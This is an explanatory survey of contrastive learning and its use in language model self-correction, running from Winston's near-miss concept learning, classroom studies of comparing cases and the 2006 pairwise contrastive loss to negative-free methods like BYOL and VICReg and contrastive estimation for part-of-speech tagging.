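# Contrastive learning and its use in language model self-correction

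## What contrastive learning and self-correction are

Contrastive learning trains a machine learning system by comparison. The system receives examples that belong together and examples that do not, or a better and a worse output for the same task, and learns from the difference between them. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020) calls this "learning by comparing" and dates the idea to the 1990s at the latest. Researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since used "contrastive" more loosely, to describe showing a model right and wrong solutions in the hope that it will make fewer mistakes or fix the ones it has made. Self-correction means that a model revises its own answer.

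The subtraction 325 − 74 shows what a comparison can add. In the correct working, the ones column gives 5 − 4 = 1. In the tens column, 2 is smaller than 7, so the pupil borrows from the hundreds and computes 12 − 7 = 5. That leaves 2 hundreds, and the answer is 251. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a study of language models that play the part of young learners, includes a fictional third-grader named Raphael, who computes 5 − 4 = 1, then 7 − 2 = 5, then brings down the 3 to get 351. Raphael subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which number each digit came from.

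A pupil who reads only the correct working sees three columns handled in turn, with nothing to show that borrowing is the crucial step. With both workings side by side, the pupil can see that they first differ in the tens column. Comparing only the final answers would suggest the wrong column, since 251 and 351 differ only in the hundreds (12 − 7 and 7 − 2 both equal 5). More correct answers may not help either, because Raphael's rule also gives the right result whenever no column needs borrowing, as in 378 − 54. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a test of AI tutoring, includes an exercise of this kind, in which one faulty rule accounts for all eight of a learner's subtractions, including the two that are correct.

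A single pair doesn't always show which mistake produced the wrong answer. A pupil who borrowed properly but forgot to reduce the 3 would also write 351, and only the written steps distinguish that slip from Raphael's rule. According to *MalruleLib* (2026), a library of mathematical misconceptions, Brown and Burton modelled systematic errors in 1978 as small edits to a correct procedure. If they were right, the most instructive wrong solution is one that differs from the right one in a single step.

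### Anchors, positives, negatives and embeddings

The parts of a comparison have standard names. The anchor is the reference item, a positive is an item similar to it, and a negative is an item different from it (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, 2026). In *FaceNet* (2015), a face recognition system, the anchor is a photograph of a person, the positive is another photograph of the same person, and the negative is a photograph of someone else.

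The network learns to represent each input as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, with similar inputs close together. Suppose each photograph gets only two numbers, with the anchor at (1, 0), the positive at (0.8, 0.6) and the negative at (0, 1). All three points are at distance 1 from the origin, so we can measure the similarity of any two by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The anchor scores 0.8 with the positive and 0 with the negative, which is the desired order. If the scores were reversed, training would adjust the network to pull the anchor and positive together and push the anchor and negative apart. The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and a contrastive loss is one that depends on such comparisons.

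Contrastive learning needs a way to decide which items match. With labelled data this is easy, because the photographs come with names. Without labels, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, the usual method is to alter the anchor, for instance by cropping a picture or changing its colours, use the altered copy as the positive, and draw the negatives at random from the rest of the data. This takes almost no effort, but the labels are then partly guesses, since a random negative for a picture of a dog may be another dog. A hard negative, such as Raphael's working, is one that resembles the positive so closely that it is difficult to tell them apart.

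These terms have slightly different meanings when applied to a language model's output. The problem 325 − 74 serves as the anchor, the better solution is the positive, and the worse one is the negative. "Positive" and "negative" here mean preferred and not preferred, and the correct solution doesn't need to lie near the problem in an embedding space.

### Changing the weights and changing the context

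A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them. Training changes the weights to lower a loss.

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. In instruction tuning, it still predicts tokens, but it trains on requests paired with suitable responses, and only its predictions of the response count. In preference tuning, each training item holds a request, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training aims to widen the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the two responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which was released with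 the data and code for every stage of its models, adds reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training favours those that score well. Where possible, the score comes from a verifier, which is a check independent of the model's own judgement, such as an answer key or a program test, that determines whether an attempt succeeded.

Pretraining alone is not contrastive in the sense used here, even though the text contains many mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks deliberately print wrong solutions and explain what went wrong. A model in pretraining learns to predict those pages like any others. It may well learn that the words "a common mistake" tend to precede a certain kind of reasoning, but the loss does not favour the right solution over the wrong one. Preference tuning does, because the comparison is part of the loss.

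After training, a user works with the model through a prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. A prompt may contain demonstrations, which are worked examples placed before the question. For example, a user could show the model three subtractions with full working and then ask for a fourth. This is called in-context learning. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) contrasts it with learning that changes the model's weights, because the model conditions its answer on the examples while its weights stay the same. The examples therefore don't carry over to a new conversation.

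The line between training and prompting is less sharp in the mathematics than in practice. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that for a standard building block of these networks, giving the model a context has the same effect as making a small change to some of its weights and running it without the context. In that sense, a prompt acts like brief training. But the equivalent change is whatever the context happens to produce, and it disappears when the context is removed. No procedure has measured how much higher the model rates the right solution than the wrong one and adjusted anything to widen that gap.

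When a model reads Raphael's working next to the correct one, no training step minimises a contrastive loss. The model may still use the comparison, but it may also benefit from the extra text for another reason, such as seeing the expected format twice. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much of the original principle carries over from training to reading.

### Self-correction, with and without a verifier

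In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define self-correction as using a model to refine a model's responses at the time of use. It often has three stages. The model writes an initial response, it or another source produces feedback on that response, and the model uses the feedback to write a refined version. Some methods skip the feedback and go straight to rewriting.

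The source of the feedback matters more than the number of stages. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model relies only on its own abilities. Other methods use a verifier or outside information, such as error messages from running the model's code, a web search, a human reader, or an answer key. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that a gain made with such help does not show that the model can find its own mistakes. A model told that its answer is wrong can improve by trying again, even if it could not have detected the error itself.

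Huang and colleagues ask why, in intrinsic self-correction, a model that can produce the corrected answer didn't give it the first time. The usual reply, which Kamoi and colleagues report as a hypothesis of earlier work, is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. This is plausible for some tasks. Checking that 251 + 74 = 325, for example, is a different and arguably simpler task than the original subtraction. Many other questions have no such independent check, so the model has to judge its reasoning with the same abilities that produced it. Huang and colleagues often saw accuracy fall in this situation.

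### Counting repairs and damage

Revision can do two things to the number of correct answers. It can turn wrong answers into right ones, and it can turn right answers into wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before revision, p(wrong→right) the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and p(right→wrong) the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

accuracy after revision = *a* × (1 − p(right→wrong)) + (1 − *a*) × p(wrong→right)

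The first term is the right answers that the model keeps, and the second is the wrong answers that it fixes. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of problems scored before and after by the same rule. The two rates have several names. Reitich calls them correction and corruption, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls them recovery and harm. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use "critique score" for the correction rate and "confidence level" for the share of right answers that the model keeps, which is one minus the harm rate.

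Take a model that starts at 80% accuracy, repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 6% of its right ones. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.752 + 0.040 = 0.792. For a thousand problems the counts are:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (800) | 752 | 48 |
| Wrong before (200) | 40 | 160 |

The model corrected a fifth of its wrong answers, but its accuracy still fell slightly, to 79.2%. It spoiled correct answers at less than a third of the rate at which it fixed wrong ones, but it had started with four times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

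Reitich turns the identity into a break-even rule. Revision helps only if the repair rate exceeds the harm rate multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*). At 80% accuracy the multiplier is 4, so a harm rate of 6% requires a repair rate above 24%. The multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a model that repaired every error would lose accuracy if it changed 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that began at 50%, with the same two rates as in the example, would rise to 57%. Comparing the gains of a weak and a strong model therefore requires knowing both rates for each. A study that reports only accuracy before and after revision gives the difference between repairs and damage, and either could be large.

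Repeated self-correction does not necessarily help either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models accuracy over many rounds, assuming that each question's repair and harm rates stay the same and that the model has access only to its latest answer. Accuracy then approaches the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If every question had the rates in the example, accuracy would approach 0.20/0.26, or about 77%, whatever the model's initial accuracy.

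The formula also shows why an answer key helps so much. In the answer-key experiments that Huang and colleagues examined, revision stops as soon as the answer is correct, so the harm rate is zero. Accuracy in the example then ends at 84%, even though the model is no better at fixing wrong answers.

### Where a contrast can act

A contrast between better and worse examples can reach a language model through its training loss, its prompt, or a store of written lessons. A contrast in the loss, as in preference tuning, changes the weights and so affects everything the model does afterwards. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, put the contrast in the prompt. They give the model a question about how many pages a letter-writer fills in a year, followed by a correct explanation and a wrong one in which the same calculations appear in the wrong places. In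 *CORE* (2026), a model compares a failed attempt at a problem with a successful one, writes down what it learns, and receives the relevant notes in its prompt when it works on a new problem. Neither method changes the weights. With *CORE*, the model reading the notes doesn't need to see the two attempts, because it can work from a conclusion already drawn, usually by the model itself.

Evaluating any of these methods requires knowing what is being contrasted, such as two images, two complete answers, or two chains of reasoning that differ in one step. It also requires knowing who or what decided which side is better, because a model's own verdict, a human preference and a program test fail in different ways. A third question, and the one published results most often leave open, is whether the contrast itself caused the improvement. A prompt with a right and a wrong solution is longer than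 a prompt with only the right one, and a method that reviews three attempts has had three chances to find the answer. Either difference could improve results without any effect from the contrast.

The remedy is a control that removes the comparison and keeps everything else the same. *CORE* has two such controls, lessons written from only a correct attempt and lessons written from only an incorrect attempt. For training on pairs, the natural control is to train on the better outputs alone. Huang and colleagues insist on comparing self-correction with methods that draw the same number of responses from the model, such as taking the majority answer from several attempts. Kamoi and colleagues add that the first answer must be the best the model can give, with the same instructions and, where possible, the same outside information as the revision. Otherwise the second answer may be better only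 because the first prompt was poor.

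## Learning a concept from an example and a near miss

Early AI research gave a precise form to the idea that a wrong example teaches most when it is almost right. *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970), an MIT doctoral thesis written under Marvin Minsky, described how a program could learn concepts such as "arch" from scenes like those children build with toy blocks. A teacher showed the program one structure at a time and labelled it as an arch or not. The most useful wrong structures were near misses, which closely resemble arches but are not arches.

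The program compared descriptions rather than pictures. In the simplest kind of description, some symbols stand for features and others for the relations between them (Minsky and Papert, 1971, *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*). A description of an arch might list two upright bricks and a third brick on top, and add that each upright supports the top one. This description becomes the program's first model of an arch, but it records only one structure and does not yet mark which details matter.

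In *Lecture 15*, a 2010 class recorded by MIT OpenCourseWare, Winston continues the example. The teacher shows the same three bricks with the top one lying on the ground, and says that this is not an arch. The program compares the new description with its model and finds that the support relations are missing. Since nothing else has changed, it adds the condition that the uprights *must* support the top. In the next near miss, the uprights are pushed together, and the description contains touch relations that the model lacks. The program adds the condition that the uprights *must not* touch. Winston points out that each lesson takes a single step, while other methods might need 10,000 trials.

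Further arches loosen the program's description of the concept, the opposite of what near misses do. If one arch has a blue top and the next has a red one, the program can stop treating the colour as important. A University of Edinburgh guide describes a later reconstruction of the program that keeps two descriptions of the concept. The lower one starts as a full description of the first arch, and the upper one starts empty, so anything fits it. New arches loosen the lower description, near misses tighten the upper one, and the program prompts for more examples until the two are the same.

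### Why the near miss has to differ in little

Suppose the teacher's wrong structure differs from the arch in five ways: the top lies on the ground, it is a wedge, it is red, the uprights touch, and one upright is taller than the other. The program cannot tell which of these differences makes the structure wrong, and more than one may. If an arch is anything that meets a list of conditions, each difference may or may not break one, and the label "not an arch" rules out only the case in which none does. That leaves 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possibilities. With a single difference there is only 2¹ − 1 = 1 possibility, so the program can identify that difference as the reason the structure is not an arch.

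Positive examples don't have this problem. If a structure differs from the model in five ways and is still an arch, none of the five original details is necessary, and the program can relax all of them together. So a teacher can choose positives that vary widely but has to choose negatives with care. Researchers who train embeddings later developed a related preference for hard negatives, although they can seldom control how many differences there are.

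The number of differences between an example and a near miss depends on how they are described. Even the fallen brick removes two support relations, one for each upright, and the program has to treat them as one change. Minsky and Papert give an example from an intelligence test, in which a large circle moves down between two drawings. A child could say that the circle moved or that the big figure moved, but only the second description also fits a drawing with a large triangle. If the description leaves out a detail, the program cannot consider it as a possible reason the near miss fails. This is one reason why *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) describes Winston's system as limited by the need for a teacher who knew how the program represented the concept internally. The teacher also had to label the near misses.

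The contrast's contribution is easy to see in a program like this. Without the fallen brick, the model would record that every arch so far had a supported top, but not whether support is required. There is less evidence on how well the method works in practice. Murdock (1997), summarizing the version Winston published in 1975, notes that it deals almost entirely with theory. The program finds a difference and records it as an explicit condition, without lowering a contrastive loss at any step. This is closer to writing down a lesson than to adjusting a network's weights.

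### Students who analysed data before a lecture

Human learners have no fixed list of features to compare, and a beginner may overlook the one that matters. Dibble tested whether comparison helps people see such features. Adults had to learn names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, one group spent 12 minutes copying the letters one by one, another spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other, and a third had no preparation. The group that contrasted the letters learned the names faster, while copying gave no advantage over no preparation. Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, cite this result and ask whether the same holds for ideas.

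In one study, university students were taught eight concepts about human memory. The contrasting cases were simplified data from classic psychology experiments, and the students had to find the important patterns and graph them. In one of these experiments, people recalled a story about a visit to the doctor. They forgot most of the unusual events but remembered that the patient had forgotten his wallet. A student may notice this exception without being able to explain it. A lecture can then supply the principle that people remember obstacles to a goal.

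In the first experiment, each student analysed the data for four of the concepts and, for the other four, read a summary that pointed out the patterns. Everyone then heard the same lecture on all eight. A week later, the 21 students who were present predicted the results of a new study, in which people would read a vague passage about washing clothes either with or without its title. Their predictions drew mainly on the concepts whose data they had analysed. On a true-or-false test, they did about equally well on both sets of concepts, averaging 93% correct, so they could recognise the summarised concepts but rarely thought to apply them.

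Analysing data is more work than reading a summary, so the second experiment made the comparison task harder. Eighteen graduate students analysed the data for one set of concepts and then read a textbook chapter about it. For the other set, they read a chapter and wrote a two- to three-page summary. The students estimated that the two assignments took about the same time, but analysis again led to more predictions. It helped even with patterns that the students had missed. They used 44% of the concepts they had overlooked in the data, but only 26% of those they had explicitly included in a summary.

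The third experiment separated the analysis from the explanation. Its 36 students worked in three groups of 12. Each group had an 80-minute session, a 30-minute session two days later, and a test a week after that. The scores are the number of predictions students made from the four concepts in question, as a share of those they could have made.

| First session | Second session | Predictions made |
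|---|---|---|
| Analyse the data | Lecture | 43.8% |
| Analyse the data | Analyse the same data again | 16.7% |
| Summarise a chapter | Lecture | 14.6% |

All the groups worked for the same time, so extra effort can't explain the result. In its first session, the best group noted only 52.1% of the relevant ideas, the fewest of any group, compared with 66.7% for the students who wrote summaries. Schwartz and Bransford conclude that students learned to see distinctions by doing the analysis, then learned from the lecture what those distinctions meant.

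However, these controls don't fully isolate the effect of contrast. No group worked through the same raw data without being able to compare cases, so some of the benefit may come from handling data or drawing graphs. Schwartz and Bransford say that comparing whole teaching methods cannot easily isolate the psychological cause. The groups were also small. The cases were different patterns of results, and none was a wrong answer, so the experiments support learning from differences in general more than learning from mistakes.

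### The pooled evidence on comparison

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments in which some learners compared cases and others learned in another way. Across 336 tests of learning, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). This means that learners who compared cases scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the others, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who compared cases scored above about 69% of the other group.

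The size of the effect depends on what the control group did. Against learners who studied only one case, d was 0.92, but those learners had also seen less material. In the fairest control, learners study the same cases as the group that compares them, but one after another. In the 202 tests of this kind, d was 0.37. This is the best estimate in the review of what comparison itself adds, and it is clearly above zero, though smaller than the headline figure.

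Alfieri and colleagues examined 15 features of the experiments that might change the effect. Four of them did so consistently:

| Feature | Condition | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| What learners looked for | Similarities | 0.68 |
| | Similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| | Differences only | −0.19 |
| When they learned the principle | After comparing | 1.18 |
| | Before comparing | 0.37 |
| | Not at all | 0.47 |
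| Kind of content | Perceptual | 0.72 |
| | Conceptual | 0.54 |
| | Procedural | 0.40 |
| Time of the test | Immediately | 0.57 |
| | Later the same day | 0.44 |
| | On a later day | 0.22 |

In the first result, learners did best when they ignored differences, but most of the experiments used two cases of the same concept, which in Winston's terms means two arches. The differences between two arches are details that don't matter, so searching for them doesn't help the learner. When an arch is paired with a near miss, the difference is what the learner needs to notice. Alfieri and colleagues similarly limit their advice to cases that illustrate a single concept or procedure. Their review is therefore strong evidence for comparing positives with positives, but provides much less evidence about comparing a positive with a negative.

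The very large effect of giving the principle afterwards also needs caution, because all of the tests behind it come from the three experiments by Schwartz and Bransford. It therefore adds no independent support for their conclusion. Later work on physics teaching does suggest the same conclusion. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, report from two studies of adolescents that explaining procedures and concepts before students try the problems can undermine their grasp of the underlying structure.

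Comparison helped in both classrooms and laboratories, and it helped whether the instructions directed learners to particular features or simply asked them to compare. Neither factor made a reliable difference, although both were expected to. The results still varied a good deal between experiments, and sampling error could not explain about 59% of that variation.

### Wrong solutions in mathematics lessons

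Among the studies that Alfieri and colleagues describe, two experiments by Richland and McDonough (2010) are the closest to Raphael's subtraction. They concern the common mathematical mistake of assuming that two quantities grow in proportion when they don't. For instance, if three workers dig a ditch in six hours, six workers at the same pace need three hours, but a student who reasons by simple proportion gets twelve. In the first experiment, one group learned directly how to use proportion correctly and practised on a worksheet. The other group compared a solution that used proportion correctly with one that misused it.

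For the second experiment, the meta-analysis gives an effect of 0.54 in favour of comparison (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.01), based on 26 learners who compared cases and 50 who did not. The true benefit could therefore be anything from negligible to very large. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the wrong solution, which could be tested by adding a group that compared two correct solutions. A group that studied the original two solutions separately would show whether comparing them mattered. Some learners may also have gained nothing or become more confused, which the group average cannot show.

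Other mathematics experiments in the review give some idea of who fails to benefit, although they used two correct methods instead of a correct and an incorrect one. In a 2009 study by Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, pupils compared two ways of solving an equation, while a control group studied the same solutions in sequence. The overall effect was −0.10, with an interval that includes zero. All seven tests in the "differences only" row of the table come from this study, and on those tests the pupils who compared did slightly worse than the control group. The same three researchers still favour the method. In *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (2017), they argue that comparison aids learning on topics as varied as telling dogs from cats and negotiating contracts.

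Prior knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. Mathematics had the smallest average effect, at 0.23, but among learners with some experience of the material the effect was about 0.45, similar to that in other subjects. Alfieri and colleagues therefore advise mathematics teachers to use comparisons with students who are at least familiar with the topic. Their evidence is mixed, since across all subjects the learners' level of experience made no reliable difference. But the advice fits the logic of the near miss, because a pupil who has never borrowed in a subtraction can see that two worked solutions differ but has no reason to think that one difference matters more than another.

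According to this line of research, a contrast helps a learner who can notice the relevant difference and state it as a rule. Winston built both abilities into his program through its vocabulary of relations and its "must" and "must not" conditions. Schwartz and Bransford's students could find many of the differences on their own, but they needed a lecture to turn them into principles they could use. *CORE* cites this research as its motivation and has a language model both notice the difference and state the rule.

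## The 2006 contrastive loss: pulling similar images together and pushing others apart

Winston's program could compare an arch with a near miss only because it already had terms for support and touching. A neural network starts from raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and has to learn which features to compare. A loss published in 2006 gave a simple way to learn them. It built on earlier networks that processed two inputs side by side.

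Becker and Hinton (1992), in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, trained small modules on neighbouring patches of an image to produce outputs that agree. The modules learned to detect depth without any labels. Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994), in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, used two copies of a network with identical weights, each processing one signature. Training made the two outputs similar for a pair of genuine signatures and very different if one was a forgery. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, the system accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun (2005), in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, applied the Siamese design to faces. Their network learns to compare faces rather than to recognise a fixed list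 of people, so it also works on people absent from training. When it accepted 5% of impostors, it rejected 1% of genuine matches in an easy set of photographs and 19% in a set with sunglasses, scarves and changing light.

### The loss for a pair

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, wanted to reduce each image to an embedding of two or three numbers, so that similar images would lie close together on a map. Their method starts from a list of pairs, each labelled similar (an anchor and a positive) or dissimilar (an anchor and a negative). A Siamese network computes both embeddings, and D is the straight-line distance between them. The loss also uses a fixed positive number m, called the margin:

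- similar pair: ½D²
- dissimilar pair: ½ · max(0, m − D)²

Training adjusts the weights to lower the total over all pairs. With m = 1, three pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Distance D | Loss | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.6 | ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 | 0.6, pulling together |
| Dissimilar | 0.4 | ½ × (1 − 0.4)² = 0.18 | 0.6, pushing apart |
| Dissimilar | 1.2 | 0 | none |

The last column gives the rate at which the loss changes with distance. Hadsell and colleagues compare this rate to the force of a spring. A spring with a rest length of zero joins each similar pair and pulls harder the further apart the two points are. The spring between dissimilar points pushes them apart when they are closer than m and exerts no force beyond that.

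The size of the margin matters little because it only sets an arbitrary scale for the map, as LeCun, Hadsell and Chopra note in their slides on *Learning Similarity Metrics with Invariances*. The cut-off that the margin creates matters more. In the 2005 face system, the loss for an impostor pair shrank exponentially with distance but never reached zero, so even distant pairs still had a small effect on training. With a margin, a dissimilar pair has no effect once its points are far enough apart, so training concentrates on the dissimilar pairs that the network still places too close together. These pairs are hard negatives, and nobody has to select them by hand, although they are close only on the network's current map.

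The labels can also conflict. Suppose image A is similar to both B and C, but B and C are dissimilar. The loss can't reach zero, because A would have to lie exactly on both B and C while B and C were at least 1 apart. The loss is lowest when B and C are two thirds apart and A is halfway between them. The pull on B towards A and the push on B away from C are then both 1/3, so B stays where it is, as does C. The total loss is 1/9 for the two similar pairs plus 1/18 for the dissimilar one, or 1/6.

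### Collapse

If we remove the dissimilar pair from this example, the best arrangement puts A, B and C at the same point, with a loss of zero. Without dissimilar pairs, a network can do the same for any number of images by ignoring its input and always giving the same output. D is then 0 for every similar pair, so the network minimises the loss without learning anything. This failure is called collapse, and Chopra and colleagues describe it as catastrophic.

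Dissimilar pairs prevent collapse because each adds ½m² to the loss when its two points coincide, which is 0.5 for m = 1. The push between the points is also strongest then. Hadsell and colleagues call the term for dissimilar pairs crucial because training on similar pairs alone would usually produce a collapsed, useless solution.

### Fours, nines and shifted digits

The first experiment used 3,000 handwritten fours and 3,000 handwritten nines. Hadsell and colleagues paired each image with the five others closest to it pixel by pixel and labelled these pairs similar, which gave 30,000 pairs. They labelled all the remaining pairs, about 18 million, dissimilar. They did not use the names of the digits, so almost nine million of the dissimilar pairs must have contained two images of the same digit.

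The trained network then placed about 2,000 new images on a two-dimensional map. The fours and nines occupied two somewhat overlapping regions, and the images were arranged mainly by the slant of the handwriting. The map thus reflected the labels, which had marked images as similar based on their pixels.

For the second experiment, the researchers added copies of every training image shifted sideways by three or six pixels in either direction, making 30,000 images in five positions. A person would barely notice these shifts, but they greatly change a pixel comparison, because a thin vertical stroke moved by three pixels may no longer overlap its old position. An image's nearest neighbours were therefore other digits in the same position. The map split into five clusters, one for each position, although each cluster was well organised inside.

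The researchers then changed the labels so that each image also counted as similar to its own shifted copies and to the shifted copies of its five neighbours. This gave an unshifted image 29 similar partners instead of five. A digit's position in the image no longer affected its place on the new map, and the shifted versions of a digit lay close together. The images and the loss had not changed, so the new pairs explain the difference.

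A third experiment did the same with lighting. It used 972 photographs of a toy airplane, taken from 18 directions and 9 heights under 6 kinds of lighting. Two images counted as similar if they came from neighbouring camera positions, whatever the lighting. After training on 660 of the images, the network arranged the other 312 on a cylinder, with camera direction changing around the cylinder and camera height changing from bottom to top. Lighting had no effect on where an image was placed. The network learned this overall arrangement from labels that indicated only which camera positions were next to each other.

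The choice of pairs therefore determines what the network ignores. If the researchers had instead called two airplane images similar when they had the same lighting, they would have trained the network to ignore camera position. Le-Khac and colleagues make the general point that defining similarity specifies which changes in the input should leave the embedding unchanged. Winston's extra arches likewise showed that colour should be ignored. The right choice depends on the task, as *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) points out. Two people may count as similar in a collection of random objects, but a face recognition system has to keep them apart.

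The evidence from these experiments consists mostly of maps, which readers have to judge by eye. One informative comparison is with locally linear embedding, an older method that places each image by treating it as a blend of its neighbours. Given the same list of neighbours for the airplane images, it still sorted them by lighting, so good pairs are not enough for every method. This doesn't show that contrasting similar and dissimilar pairs made the difference, because the older method also lacks a neural network, which could explain the result instead.

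### Avoiding collapse without negatives

Several later methods do without negatives, which is surprising if negatives are crucial. The idea is older than the 2006 loss. Galland and Hinton (1989), in *Discovering high order features with mean field modules*, noticed that two modules trained to agree quickly collapse to being "on" all the time, which gives perfect agreement. Their remedy was to maximise mutual information, a measure of how much one output reveals about the other. Two modules that are always on get the worst possible score, zero bits, because neither ever varies. If both are on in the same half of the cases and off in the rest, they share one bit.

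Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced BYOL in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. The method makes two altered copies of a picture and gives each to a different network. The first network has an extra part, the predictor, which is trained to predict the second network's output. Training directly updates only the first network and its predictor. The second, called the target network, changes slowly because its weights are a running average of the first network's weights. The loss contains no negatives, and a constant output would still reduce it to zero.

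Grill and colleagues tested which parts prevent collapse by removing them, both with and without negatives in the loss. They trained a simple classifier on the finished representations and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy.

| Predictor | Target network | Without negatives | With negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
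| Yes | Yes | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Yes | No | 0.3% | 69.1% |
| No | Yes | 0.2% | 70.7% |
| No | No | 0.1% | 69.4% |

Every version works with negatives, but only the complete BYOL works without them. Adding negatives to the complete BYOL brings no benefit, and the small loss in the first row disappears after retuning. Either negatives or the predictor and target network together are therefore enough to prevent collapse.

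It is less clear why BYOL's protection works. Grill and colleagues suggest that, with a good predictor, the prediction error rises if the first network discards information, because the predictor can then only predict an average. The target network may help by changing slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. Their finding that the method reached 66.5% without a separate target network when the predictor learned faster supports this.

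*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) prevents collapse more directly. One term in its loss brings the embeddings of two altered copies of a picture together. A second term adds a penalty whenever a coordinate of the embedding varies too little across a batch, the group of images that the network processes at once. The penalty is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the standard deviation of that coordinate, apart from a tiny correction. If all the images share one embedding, s is close to zero and the penalty for each coordinate is about 1. A third term discourages the coordinates from repeating the same information. VICReg reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and *Radial-VCReg* (2026) develops the approach further.

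Like the 2006 loss for dissimilar pairs, the second term applies a penalty below a threshold and none above it. The variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between all pairs, so keeping the variance high keeps different images apart on average. VICReg therefore still depends on differences between images, even though it has no list of negative pairs.

Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove a related connection in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*. Suppose a table has one column for each image and one row for each coordinate of the embedding. A contrastive method reduces the overlap between columns, and VICReg's third term reduces the overlap between rows, where overlap is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The squared overlaps add up to the same total for columns as for rows, if we include the overlap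 of each column or row with itself and count each pair in both orders. For example, two images with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give a total of 2.72 either way. When every row and every column has a fixed length, lowering one kind of overlap therefore lowers the other. With careful tuning, Garrido and colleagues also brought SimCLR, a contrastive method, up to VICReg's accuracy. Their proof does not cover BYOL.

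Even where negatives are optional, they can change what a network learns. SimCLR treats the other images in a batch as negatives and uses a version of InfoNCE, a loss that rewards picking the true match out of many alternatives. When Grill and colleagues stopped altering the colours of the copies, SimCLR's accuracy fell by 22.2 percentage points, while that of BYOL, which uses no negatives, fell by 9.1. A network trained with negatives learns whichever difference most easily separates them from positives, which may not be the one its designers intended. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours and different photographs usually don't, so the network can tell positives from negatives by colour alone and has little reason to learn about shapes.

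In the digit experiments, the negatives mainly kept the map spread out, which other mechanisms, such as VICReg's variance term, can also do. The researchers had not chosen these negatives to illustrate any particular error. A skilled forgery is a more informative negative because it shows that a signature can have the right shape and still be wrong, information that a variance term could not supply. When a language model reads a wrong solution in its prompt, no training is under way that could collapse, so any benefit from the contrast has to come from what the wrong solution shows about the error.

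## Picking the true example out of many: contrastive estimation and InfoNCE

The 2006 loss scores each pair separately. A second family of losses places the true example among several alternatives and rewards the model for giving it a large share of the total score. The alternatives that most resemble the true example have the most influence on training. An early case comes from language, where corrupting a correct example is an easy way to make a wrong one.

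### Real sentences and damaged ones

Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, trained a model to mark words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, using text without any such labels. The standard method for this task, expectation-maximization (EM), adjusts a model to make the observed sentences as probable as possible. Probabilities add up to one, so making some sentences more probable makes others less so, and EM leaves open which ones. Smith and Eisner specify them. They give each sentence a neighbourhood, which contains the sentence itself and slightly altered versions of it, and train the model to maximise

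p(sentence | neighbourhood) = score of the sentence / total score of the neighbourhood

A sentence's score is the sum of the scores of every possible way to label its words, because the correct labels are unknown. For example, "Natural language is a delicate thing" has five pairs of adjacent words, so swapping one pair at a time gives five altered versions. If all six versions have the same score, the real sentence has a probability of 1/6. If training raises the real sentence's score to five times that of each altered version, its probability becomes 5/(5 + 5) = 1/2. This calculation needs only six scores, whereas adding up the scores of all possible sentences often takes too much computation.

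None of the five swaps produces normal English. All the versions contain the same words, so the model can't use vocabulary to pick out the real sentence. It has to learn something about word order, such as that "a" comes before "delicate" and "delicate" before "thing", and parts of speech are a good way to express such patterns.

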